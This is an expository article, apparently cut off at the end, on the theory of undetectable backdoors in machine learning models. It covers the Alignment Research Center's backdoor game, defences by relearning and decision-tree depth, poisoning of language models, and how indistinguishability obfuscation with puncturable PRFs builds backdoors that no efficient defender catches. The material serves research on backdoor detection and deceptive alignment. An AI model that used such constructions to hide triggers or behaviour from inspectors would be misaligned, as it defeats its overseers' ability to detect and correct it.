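# Indistinguishability obfuscation and backdoors that no efficient defender can catch

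## What are a backdoor, a white-box defender and an obfuscated program?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that someone plants so that the model behaves differently on a few rare inputs, called triggers, and as before on the rest. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of several equivalent programs was the original. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) connected the two in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. They proved that if iO exists, along with a more basic tool called a one-way function, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender catches noticeably more often than by flipping a coin, even when the defender has the whole program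 and the trigger.

### A bank buys a model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the threat with a bank that hires an outside consultancy to automate its loan approvals. The consultancy builds a model that predicts whether an applicant will default, and the model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the consultancy has planted a backdoor. A small edit to an application, such as a slightly different salary or address, gets it approved even if a model without the backdoor would have rejected it. The consultancy can then sell "guaranteed approval" to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests don't catch the backdoor because past applications almost never contain the edit.

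The crudest backdoor uses a password. The program approves a loan application if the last digits of the numbers in it spell out a secret string, and otherwise runs the honest model. Kalavasis and colleagues point out two flaws. Anyone who reads the code will see the password check, and will also see the password, which they can then use to get loans approved.

How much the flaws matter depends on what the bank can see. With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and see their scores. Even the crude backdoor is quite safe in this case. If the password is a random string of 128 bits, a million guesses have about a one in 10³² chance of hitting it. With white-box access, the bank has the full description of the model, meaning its architecture and weights, or its circuit. The crude backdoor then fails at once, and the attacker needs a way to keep the check in the program while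 making it unreadable.

The defender's task can be static or runtime detection. In static detection, the bank must decide whether the model contains a backdoor before any suspect application has come in. In runtime detection, an application has arrived and the bank must decide whether it triggers a backdoor, so the defender has the input as an extra clue. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on runtime detection because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already built backdoors in 2022 that defeat static detection, including some, for a restricted family of models, that survive white-box inspection. Catching triggers as they arrive is also enough protection if the attacker gets only one chance to alter the model. A backdoor that beats a white-box defender at runtime is therefore much more worrying than one that only passes accuracy tests.

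### Circuits, efficient algorithms and negligible chances

Proving anything about all possible defenders requires a simple model of a program. The usual choice is the Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes a fixed number of bits, n, and outputs one or more bits. Its size is roughly its number of gates. Circuits can express any computation on inputs of a fixed length, including running a neural network whose weights have finite precision. Kalavasis and colleagues translate neural networks into circuits and back, which lets them apply circuit obfuscation to neural networks.

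A function class is a set of functions that share a form of description, such as all functions computable by circuits of a certain size or by decision trees of a certain size. Formally, Christiano and colleagues treat a class as a rule for reading strings of bits as functions, and their white-box defender receives the string. Obfuscation depends on the distinction between the string and the function, because one function has many descriptions, and some are far harder to understand than others.

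An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. It may make random choices. For n = 128, an algorithm that runs in n³ steps takes about two million steps, while one that tries every 128-bit string takes about 3 × 10³⁸. In cryptography, n is often also the security parameter, which the designer increases to make attacks harder.

A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial. More exactly, μ(n) is negligible if for every positive polynomial p there is some N such that μ(n) < 1/p(n) for all n > N. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. If an attack succeeds with negligible probability, an efficient attacker who repeats it as often as time allows still has only a negligible probability of success. Efficiency and negligibility both describe behavior as n grows, so on their own they do not determine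 how safe a circuit of a given size is.

Now suppose that someone draws a sample from one of two distributions, X or Y, and hands it to an examiner who must say which. The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1]| ≤ a negligible function of n.

The definition only rules out examiners who must finish in polynomial time, so one with unlimited time might still tell X from Y easily. If X is indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, then X is also indistinguishable from Z, because the gap between X and Z is at most the sum of the other two gaps. A proof that gets from one distribution to another through intermediate ones is called a hybrid argument.

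Three more tools build on these definitions.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is quick, but recovering them from the product seems to be slow. Formally, a function f is one-way if some efficient algorithm computes f(x), but every efficient algorithm that is given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output.

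A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic function G that stretches an n-bit seed into a longer string, perhaps 2n bits. When the seed is random, G's output is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string of the same length, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. This holds even though, for 2n-bit outputs, G can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, a vanishing fraction.

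A pseudorandom function, or PRF, is a family of efficiently computable functions, one for each key K, whose outputs look random without the key. More precisely, no efficient algorithm that queries a function at inputs of its choice can tell, with more than negligible advantage, whether it is querying the family's function under a random key or a truly random function. Describing a truly random function on n bits takes a table with 2ⁿ entries, while describing a function in the family takes only a short key.

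Cryptographers know how to build both pseudorandom generators and PRFs from any one-way function, so assuming the first tool supplies the other two.

### The ideal obfuscator, and why it cannot exist

Programmers have scrambled their code for decades, often to stop customers from modifying it. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, likens this scrambling to the Caesar cipher and notes that people regularly break it. The consultancy in the example wants a method with a security proof.

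The systematic theory goes back to a 2001 conference paper whose journal version is Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They asked for an algorithm O that takes a circuit C and outputs a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. On top of that came the security condition, the "virtual black box" property. For every efficient algorithm A that inspects O(C), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query C as a black box, is told nothing but C's size, and does just as well:

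|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S with black-box access to C outputs 1]| ≤ a negligible function of the size of C.

Having the code would be no more useful than being able to run it. An obfuscator like this would fix the consultancy's crude backdoor by hiding the password check, since white-box access would reveal no more than black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no such general-purpose obfuscator exists. The shortest version of the argument is in a set of lecture slides, Block (2026), *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*. Choose three random n-bit secrets a, b and c, and write a program P that treats its input x as follows:

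- if x = a, output b;
- if x, read as the code of a program and run on a, outputs b, then output c;
- otherwise, output a fixed "nothing" symbol.

A user with black-box access to P sees only "nothing" unless they query a or submit a program that outputs b on a. Each query does one of these with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, so the chance of success after q queries is at most 2q/2ⁿ, which is negligible for any efficient user. But anyone who has the code of an obfuscated version P′, however it was obfuscated, can learn the secret c by running P′ on its own code. Since P′ computes the same function as P, it outputs b on a. Its code therefore satisfies the second rule, so P′ outputs c.

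(There is a wrinkle about how long to run x before giving up, which a time limit takes care of.)

The argument has to change for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length and the obfuscated circuit may be too long to be its own input. The solution is to use encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. The circuit outputs an encryption of a. Someone who has the obfuscated circuit then evaluates it gate by gate on the encrypted a and gets an encryption of b. Giving this to the circuit as input yields c. Block's slides assume a fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets anyone do the gate-by-gate evaluation. Barak and colleagues need only one-way functions, because they build the operations on encrypted bits into the circuit itself. They also show that an efficient ideal obfuscator would produce one-way functions, so the impossibility result for efficient obfuscators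 needs no assumption.

The theorem shows that no single compiler can provide ideal obfuscation for every program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it does not rule out ideal obfuscation of particular useful functions. Under strong assumptions, researchers have achieved it for some very simple functions, such as one that outputs 1 on a single secret input.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

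The same paper proposed a weaker goal, which the argument above does not touch. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is a probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm iO that satisfies three conditions. First, iO(C) computes the same function as C. Second, iO(C) is at most polynomially larger than C. Third, for every efficient algorithm A there is a negligible function μ such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and give the same output on every input,

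|Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ μ(k).

Here is about the smallest interesting pair. Both circuits take two bits, x and y, and output 1 exactly when the bits differ:

- C₁ = (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)
- C₂ = (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y)

Each uses five gates. C₁ checks the two ways in which the bits can differ, while C₂ checks that at least one bit is 1 and at least one is 0. If someone tosses a coin, obfuscates C₁ or C₂ accordingly and publishes the result, a reader should be unable to work out which line of reasoning the original author used. (Strictly, the guarantee concerns families of ever larger circuits, so a five-gate pair can only illustrate it.)

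Without the equal-size condition, the obfuscation of a bloated circuit would have to look like the obfuscation of the smallest circuit for the same function, so it could be only polynomially larger than that smallest circuit. The obfuscator would then also have to compress programs extraordinarily well. The condition is easy to meet, since the smaller circuit can be padded with idle gates until the sizes match.

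iO is easy for circuits as small as these. The obfuscator can list all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the same function as its input, so C₁ and C₂ produce identical output. Barak and colleagues used this method to show that inefficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The method's running time grows very quickly with circuit size. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the search becomes fast and iO exists, but one-way functions do not. The Alignment Research Center's theorem therefore has to assume one-way functions separately. Whether efficient iO exists alongside one-way functions depends on unproved hardness assumptions.

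The definition may seem of little use here, because it covers only pairs of circuits that behave identically, and a backdoored model is designed to behave differently from the original. Barak and colleagues raised the same worry when they introduced the definition.

iO hides as much as any obfuscator could. Suppose there is a better obfuscator, Best, whose output size depends only on the size of its input. If a circuit C is padded to the size of Best(C), the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable. But iO(Best(C)) cannot reveal more than Best(C) does, because anyone who has Best(C) can run iO on it. So iO applied to the padded C hides from efficient examiners whatever Best would have hidden. In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) made this idea a definition, which requires that whatever an efficient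 learner extracts from the obfuscation of one circuit, an efficient simulator can extract from any other circuit of the same size and behaviour. They proved that for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to iO. The proof needs iO to be efficient because the simulator obfuscates the circuit it has and runs the learner on the result.

Although iO is the "best possible" obfuscation, it can't hide a secret that every program for a function reveals, as with the program P above. Goldwasser and Rothblum give a simpler example using ordered binary decision diagrams, a restricted type of program in which each function has a unique smallest form that is easy to find. Printing that form is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for this type of program. But if the function outputs 1 on only one input, which is secret, anyone can read that input from the diagram.

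Combined with pseudorandomness, iO can also hide differences in behaviour, by a standard argument. Take a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to 2n, and for any 2n-bit string t let T(t) be the circuit that, on input x, outputs 1 if G(x) = t and 0 otherwise. Pick a secret seed s at random and set t = G(s). The circuit T(G(s)) outputs 1 on s and 0 almost everywhere else, so it is the constant-0 function with a backdoor whose trigger is s. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, padded to the same size. Z and T(G(s)) compute different functions, so the definition of iO does not apply to them directly.

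Now replace G(s) with a truly random 2n-bit string r. No efficient examiner of the obfuscated circuit will notice, since anyone who could notice could also tell G's outputs from random strings by building the circuit around a given string, obfuscating it and examining the result. The chance that r is an output of G is at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, so T(r) almost certainly outputs 0 on every input, as Z does, and the definition of iO now applies. Together, the two steps show that iO(T(G(s))) is computationally indistinguishable from iO(Z), so an efficient examiner with the complete code cannot tell the circuit with a backdoor from the clean one.

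This backdoor defeats only static detection. A defender who receives s at runtime can run the circuit on it and detect the backdoor, because the output is 1 where a constant-0 function should give 0. To avoid detection at runtime, the attacker needs an original function whose correct value at the trigger the defender cannot predict. Pseudorandom functions serve this purpose.

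## When can a defender catch a backdoor?

Christiano and colleagues studied when defence is possible by modelling runtime detection with white-box access as a game between an attacker and a defender. A class of functions is defendable if some method lets the defender win most of the time, whatever the attacker does.

### The backdoor game

The players use a class F of functions that take n bits and output one bit, such as "approve" or "reject". (Models with longer outputs fit too. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post accompanying the paper, suggests reading such a model one bit at a time.) We can imagine a referee who makes the random choices.

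1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger t at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g, also from F.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender gets f and a fresh random input from D. On tails, the defender gets g and t.
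5. The defender answers "accept" if the pair looks ordinary, or "reject" if it looks like a backdoored function and its trigger.

The backdoored function is ε-valid if it meets two conditions:

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and g(t) ≠ f(t).

So g may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and it must differ from f on the trigger. If g fails either condition, the defender automatically wins when the coin lands tails. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

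The defender gets the input, the full description of the function, the values of ε and δ, and as many further random inputs from D as they have time for, each labelled by that same function. But they never see the other function, so a defender who holds g can't compare it with f. Tossing a coin wins half the time, so a defender's confidence is only meaningful above 1/2.

In the loan example, the consultancy would first choose an honest model. A random applicant would then ask for a favour, and the consultancy would have to reverse the model's decision on that applicant while changing at most a fraction ε of all decisions.

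### Why the trigger is random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would generally be hopeless. The attacker could take two functions in F that agree on almost all inputs, call one the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. A defender could not tell from the functions which was the original, since the attacker could just as easily have swapped their roles.

The attacker must commit to f before seeing the trigger, even if the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues show why with a simple class of functions. The class consists of the 2ⁿ indicator functions I_a, one for each n-bit string a, where I_a outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other input. The distribution D is uniform.

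If the attacker could see t before choosing f, they would choose f = I_t and g = I_b, where b is another random string. These functions differ only at t and b, so g is valid as long as ε is at least 2/2ⁿ. On heads, the defender gets I_t and an unrelated random input. On tails, they get I_b and t. (The attacker can adjust for the rare case where b equals t.) Either way, the defender gets a random indicator function and an unrelated random input, with exactly the same distribution, so no defender can beat a coin toss, however much computing power they have. The attacker has cheated by starting with the odd behaviour at t in f and removing it in g, instead of planting a backdoor.

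The real order of moves prevents this, because the attacker commits to a function f = I_a before the trigger t is drawn. The trigger almost certainly differs from a, so f(t) = 0 and a backdoored function must output 1 on t. The only function in the class that does so is I_t. The defender can therefore reject any function that outputs 1 on the input they were given, and errs with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

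The random trigger still gives the defender a large advantage. Real attackers often choose their triggers, as the consultancy does when it sells a particular edit to an application, so a defence that wins this game may fail against them. An attack that succeeds even with a random trigger is more worrying, because an attacker who can choose the trigger can also pick it at random.

### Defenders with unlimited time

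If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on how varied the functions in F are, as measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because on any single input some function outputs 1 and another outputs 0, but no function outputs 1 on more than one input. The Alignment Research Center puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly the number of parameters.

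Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". As n grows, the confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F).

Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch, because a function g that matches f almost everywhere and still differs from it at a random t must be a rather unusual member of the class, and a defender can exploit that.

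Call the function in hand h and the suspect input z. If the defender knew f(z), they could compare it with h(z). The two agree if h is the original, and differ if h has a valid backdoor and z is the trigger. The defender can't look up f(z), but h agrees with f almost everywhere, so random examples labelled by h are nearly all correct examples of f. This leads to the following defence:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with h.
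2. From these examples alone, predict the label of z.
3. Repeat r times with fresh examples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from h(z). Otherwise accept.

For the second step, the proof uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. For any class of VC dimension d and any distribution, their method predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m. The voting scheme follows one that Hanneke and colleagues used in 2022 against tampering with training data.

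The sample size is a compromise. A larger sample gives better predictions, but it is more likely to include an input on which g differs from f, and one such example can make a prediction wrong.

For example, suppose a class has VC dimension 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), so each prediction uses 200,000 examples. If the defender holds g, the probability that g and f disagree on at least one of these examples is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 20%. If they agree on all of them, the prediction of f(z) is still wrong with probability at most 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%.

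Voting corrects for the spoiled samples. Since each round uses fresh examples, the chance that a quarter or more of the r rounds are spoiled is at most exp(−r/200). With 2,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.00005.

Voting doesn't help with the 0.5% of predictions that fail, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample, and for those the predictions fail in every round. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality. If predictions fail 0.5% of the time on average, they fail in at least half the rounds with probability at most 1%, and in at least a quarter of the rounds with probability at most 2%. On heads there are no spoiled samples, so the defender errs only if about half of the predictions fail, which has probability at most 1%. On tails, spoiled samples may account for a quarter of the votes, so failures in another quarter could be enough to cause an error, which has probability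 at most 2%. These bounds average 1.5%, so the defender wins with probability at least 0.985. The general guarantee is 1 − 15dε.

This argument depends on the trigger t being random, because the 0.5% is an average over inputs drawn from D. An attacker who could choose t would look for an input that the method gets wrong.

The other half of the theorem is an attack. The attacker finds 1,000 inputs that F shatters and sets one of them, s, aside. D gives probability 10⁻⁶ to each of the other 999 and the remaining 0.999001 to s. The original function f outputs 0 on s and a random label on each of the 999. If the trigger t is one of the 999, the attacker chooses a function g in F that agrees with f on all 1,000 inputs except t. Such a g exists because F shatters these inputs.

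Flipping one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so g with its trigger looks exactly like f with a random input from the 999, and the defender can only guess between them. But the referee draws one of those inputs with probability only 0.000999, and the defender still wins half of those games. So no defender can win with probability above 1 − ½ × 0.000999, or about 0.9995. In general, the limit is 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or 1/2 if that is larger.

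The two bounds on the failure probability ε differ by a factor of about 30. For VC dimension 1,000, the defence provably beats guessing when ε is below 1 in 30,000, and no defender can beat guessing against the attack once ε reaches 1 in 999. The defence uses h only to get labels, while the attack works even against a defender who reads h's full description. In the worst case, white-box access therefore increases the ε that a defender with unlimited time can tolerate by at most a constant factor.

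A defender with unlimited computation is unrealistic but still useful to study, because theoretical algorithms that need a lot of computation sometimes have approximations that need less (Hilton, 2024, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*). Here the approximation would be to train several new models on the suspect model's outputs and compare their majority answer with its own, which the Alignment Research Center calls "distillation plus ensembling". If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, the proof covers only backdoors that affect fewer than 1 input in 30 billion. However, VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and if training needs fewer examples than they suggest, the defence could also work against backdoors that affect a larger share of inputs.

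An appendix to the paper, building on earlier work by Dmitry Vaintrob, describes an alternative to relearning. The defender draws a single function q from the neighbourhood of h and rejects if q(z) ≠ h(z). The probability of drawing q is proportional to a prior weight times exp(−m · |q − h|), where |q − h| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ. With m = 1/ε, replacing f by g makes any function at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be drawn, so the attacker has little influence on the draw. For a suitable prior, the failure probability is at most of order dε log(1/(dε)), which is slightly worse than with relearning. But the defender needs only one draw and might approximate it by slightly perturbing the weights of the network they already have.

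### Efficient defenders

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't establish what a defender with realistic computing power can do. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a defender whose running time is polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. Without the condition on ε, the attack on a shattered set would make nearly every class undefendable, even by defenders with unlimited time.

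Replacing the slow prediction method with a fast learning algorithm is one way to make the defence efficient. The standard notion is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner sees random examples labelled by an unknown function in F and outputs a hypothesis, a program that predicts labels. For any distribution and any function in F, with high probability the hypothesis must be wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if the learner's running time is polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. Conjunctions, such as "x₃ AND NOT x₇", are a simple example of such a class.

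Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, and the proof reuses the voting defence. Suppose the defender wants δ = 0.1. They set both of the learner's tolerances to δ/12, or 1/120, so a prediction at a random input is wrong with probability at most 1/60. The learner needs a polynomial number of examples, M. If ε is below 1/(5M), a sample from g contains no disagreement with f with probability at least 4/5, as before. The defender then takes 461 votes, slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ). The total chance of failure is at most 3/60 from bad predictions plus about 0.05 from samples that contain disagreements, or just under 0.1.

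Some attackers are also limited by what can be learned efficiently. In the game, the attacker writes down g directly, but many attacks on real models work by poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the response they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of random examples. To acquire the backdoor, the model must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the same training procedure and recover the rule about equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

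Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position. Neither did better than chance when the key was uniformly random, which made recovering the rule a hard problem from lattice cryptography. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, but the defender in the backdoor game has only one suspect input and no label. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights.

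### Easy to defend but hard to learn

Christiano and colleagues prove that the converse fails, at least in an idealised setting where any program can consult a random oracle. The oracle is an imaginary public table that lists a random bit for every string. Each n-bit key K defines a function whose value at x is the table's entry for the string K followed by x.

These functions are hard to learn because they have no pattern. If the learner is allowed 1.5ⁿ steps, a limit that grows exponentially with n, then for n = 20 it has about 3,325 steps and can output at most about 2³³²⁵ different hypotheses. Each hypothesis has probability at most e⁻¹³¹⁰⁷² of matching a random function on at least three quarters of the million or so inputs, so the probability that any of them does is still negligible.

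Defence, on the other hand, is trivial. With high probability, any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid g, and the defender wins by always accepting.

A version without backdoors is a somewhat trivial example, so the paper also gives one in which they do exist. Each function now has one special input on which its output may differ from the table, and its description lists the key, the special input and the output there. The attacker can always plant a valid backdoor under the uniform distribution, and the class is still hard to learn, but the defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the special one. This defence depends on the description showing the special input openly, and obfuscation hides that input when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits.

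The random oracle is hard to remove. A random table fixed in advance could replace it, but the table would take up exponential space, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table, assuming one-way functions exist. Their proof doesn't carry over directly because two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly identical functions, and an attacker could then use one as a backdoored version of the other.

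### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A tree tests one input bit at a time, branching left on 0 and right on 1, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Its size is its number of leaves. Here D must be uniform.

It seems to be unknown whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may also request labels for inputs of its choice. A defender who holds the tree can supply those labels, so the relearning defence works, but this defence generally requires evaluating the tree many times. Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no random examples.

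The defender runs the tree on the suspect input, counts the distinct variables tested along the way (the depth of the leaf), and rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

where s is the maximum number of leaves. The left-hand side is the fraction of all inputs that reach that leaf. For s = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0001. A leaf at depth 13 receives about 0.00012 of inputs, and one at depth 14 about 0.00006, so the defender rejects at depth 14 or more.

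False alarms are rare because the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. Each leaf at depth 14 or more receives at most 0.01% of inputs, so together these leaves receive at most 10%.

To see why the rule catches backdoors, consider the leaf that t reaches in f and the leaf that it reaches in g. Every input that reaches both leaves gets the wrong output from g. Following both paths fixes at most depth(f, t) + depth(g, t) bits, so the fraction of such inputs is at least

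2^(−depth(f, t) − depth(g, t)),

and it can't exceed ε, because g is valid. The proof requires ε < δ²/s², which is 10⁻⁸ here. Since the referee draws t after the attacker has fixed f, t reaches a leaf of f at depth 13 or less with probability at least 0.9. In that case the leaf in g must be at depth 14 or more, or the product would be too large. So the defender catches the trigger at least 90% of the time. Put simply, a tree can change its answer on a tiny fraction of inputs only by testing many bits to single them out, and the length of the path gives this away.

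The argument relies on each test halving the remaining inputs, so D has to be uniform or close to it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant over large regions of inputs, and perhaps for other distributions.

### Mechanistic defences

The tree defence runs the tree only on the suspect input and checks whether the tree's path to its output is unusual. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the function's structure in this way.

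Boolean formulas are an obvious next candidate. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. By analogy with trees, a defender could record the bits that enter each gate on the suspect input, and reject if any gate receives a combination that would be very unlikely on a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence. With four variables, the original and backdoored formulas are:

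- f = x₃ AND x₄
- g = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

Multiplying out the second one gives (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄), so g differs from f only on the input 1110. The backdoor is easy to spot in the multiplied-out version because the part that detects x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 is usually off, and with more variables it would almost always be off. In the nested version, x₄ enters at several stages, so intermediate results are often 1 for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. On the trigger input they are 1 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, but each gate still receives a common pair of bits.

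The construction extends to any number of variables. With 30 variables, g differs from f on about one input in a billion, yet every gate receives each of the four possible pairs of bits with probability at least 1/8 on a random input. In the multiplied-out version, the corresponding part outputs 1 on only about one input in 540 million. This suggests that the defender should rewrite the formula before checking its gates, but the researchers don't give a general way to do so.

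The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the name mechanistic anomaly detection for the broader hope of noticing when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well.

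The main open question about the game is whether an efficient defender can catch backdoors in polynomial-size formulas. These formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from an input to the output has a number of gates proportional to log n. Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn this class if computing discrete cube roots, a problem related to breaking RSA encryption, is hard. Under that assumption, the defence by PAC learning fails. But obfuscation doesn't obviously give an attack either. The attacker must choose g from the same class, and the obfuscated circuit may be too deep to belong to it, because the definition of iO limits only the circuit's size.

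Christiano and colleagues ask whether the class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. If it is, it would give them a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which they still lack. The question still seems open. As of November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's recent posts don't address it, and deal largely with estimating a neural network's average output from its weights instead of from samples.

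## How does obfuscation defeat every efficient defender?

Christiano and colleagues (ITCS 2025) prove that if one-way functions and efficient iO both exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. Under their attack, efficient defenders do barely better than a coin toss at best. For any polynomial p, a defender who runs in polynomial time wins the backdoor game with probability below 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough. This is stronger than the proof needed, since an attack that kept every efficient defender's chance of winning below 90% would have been enough.

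The attack also changes the original function f as little as possible, because the backdoored function g differs from f only on the trigger t. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, so ε = 2⁻ⁿ. Backdoors this rare are the easiest for a defender with unlimited time to catch.

### An unlimited defender would win

If every circuit in the class can be described in at most R bits, the class contains at most 2ᴿ functions. Shattering d inputs takes 2ᵈ different functions, so the VC dimension is at most R. With ε = 2⁻ⁿ, the defence by relearning and voting therefore fails with probability at most 15R/2ⁿ, which is negligible because R is polynomial in n. For n = 128 and circuits described in a trillion bits, the bound is about 4 in 10²⁶.

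Brute force would also beat this particular attack. The original function is a PRF with an n-bit key, and the defender can label any number of random inputs by running the circuit. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, point out that a number of examples proportional to the key length is in principle enough to learn a PRF. With a 128-bit key, 12,000 examples are plenty. The defender tries keys until one reproduces all 12,000 labels. The probability that even one key wrong on more than 1% of inputs passes this test is less than one in ten trillion. The key that passes therefore predicts f(t) correctly at least 99% of the time, and the defender compares this prediction with the circuit's output on t.

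But there are 2¹²⁸ keys to try. At a billion billion keys a second, the search could last about ten trillion years.

Finding a key is slow, even though checking one is quick. If P = NP, finding one would also be quick, so the theorem requires one-way functions. The circuit contains all the information the defender needs, and the defender loses only because they can't process it in time.

### A pseudorandom function with one value missing

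A PRF is a natural choice for the original function, but its security is defined only against people who can query it and don't have the key. A white-box defender has the whole program, and if they can read the key in it, they can compute every value of the function.

The attacker therefore uses a puncturable PRF. It comes with an efficient procedure that takes a key K and a point t and produces a punctured key, written K{t}, with two properties:

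- K{t} gives the same output as K on every input except t.
- Someone who has K{t} and t can't efficiently tell the true output on t from a random string.

Puncturability is a stronger requirement than ordinary pseudorandomness. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that every puncturable family is a PRF, but the reverse may not hold, because an adversary to a puncturable PRF gets working code for every unpunctured input instead of just answers to queries.

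Several groups of cryptographers observed in 2013 and 2014 that a 1984 construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has the extra property. It needs only a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its input, which can be built from one-way functions. The construction is a binary tree in which each node holds a string called a seed, and the seed at the root is the key K. If a node holds the seed s, its left child holds G₀(s), the left half of G(s), and its right child holds G₁(s), the right half. The bits of an input give a path down from the root, left for each 0 and right for each 1, and the string at the leaf is the function's output.

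With 3-bit inputs the tree has eight leaves. The input 101 goes right, left and right, so its output is

G₁(G₀(G₁(K))).

To puncture the key at 101, the attacker hands over the seeds of the nodes that hang off this path:

- the seed at node 0, which gives the outputs on 000, 001, 010 and 011;
- the seed at node 11, which gives the outputs on 110 and 111;
- the seed at leaf 100, which is itself the output on 100.

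These cover the other seven inputs. The seeds at the root, at 1 and at 10 stay secret, because anyone with one of them could compute the output on 101.

That output looks random even to someone who has the three seeds. K is random and they never see it, so the seeds at 0 and 1 look like two independent random strings and can be replaced with truly random ones without their noticing. The seed at 1 is now also a random string they never see, so the same reasoning applies to its children, 10 and 11, and then to 100 and 101, the children of 10. After these three replacements, the string at 101 is random and independent of the three seeds in the punctured key. Three more replacements, in reverse order, restore the genuine seeds at 0, 11 and 100 but leave the random string at 101. The true output is therefore indistinguishable from a random string.

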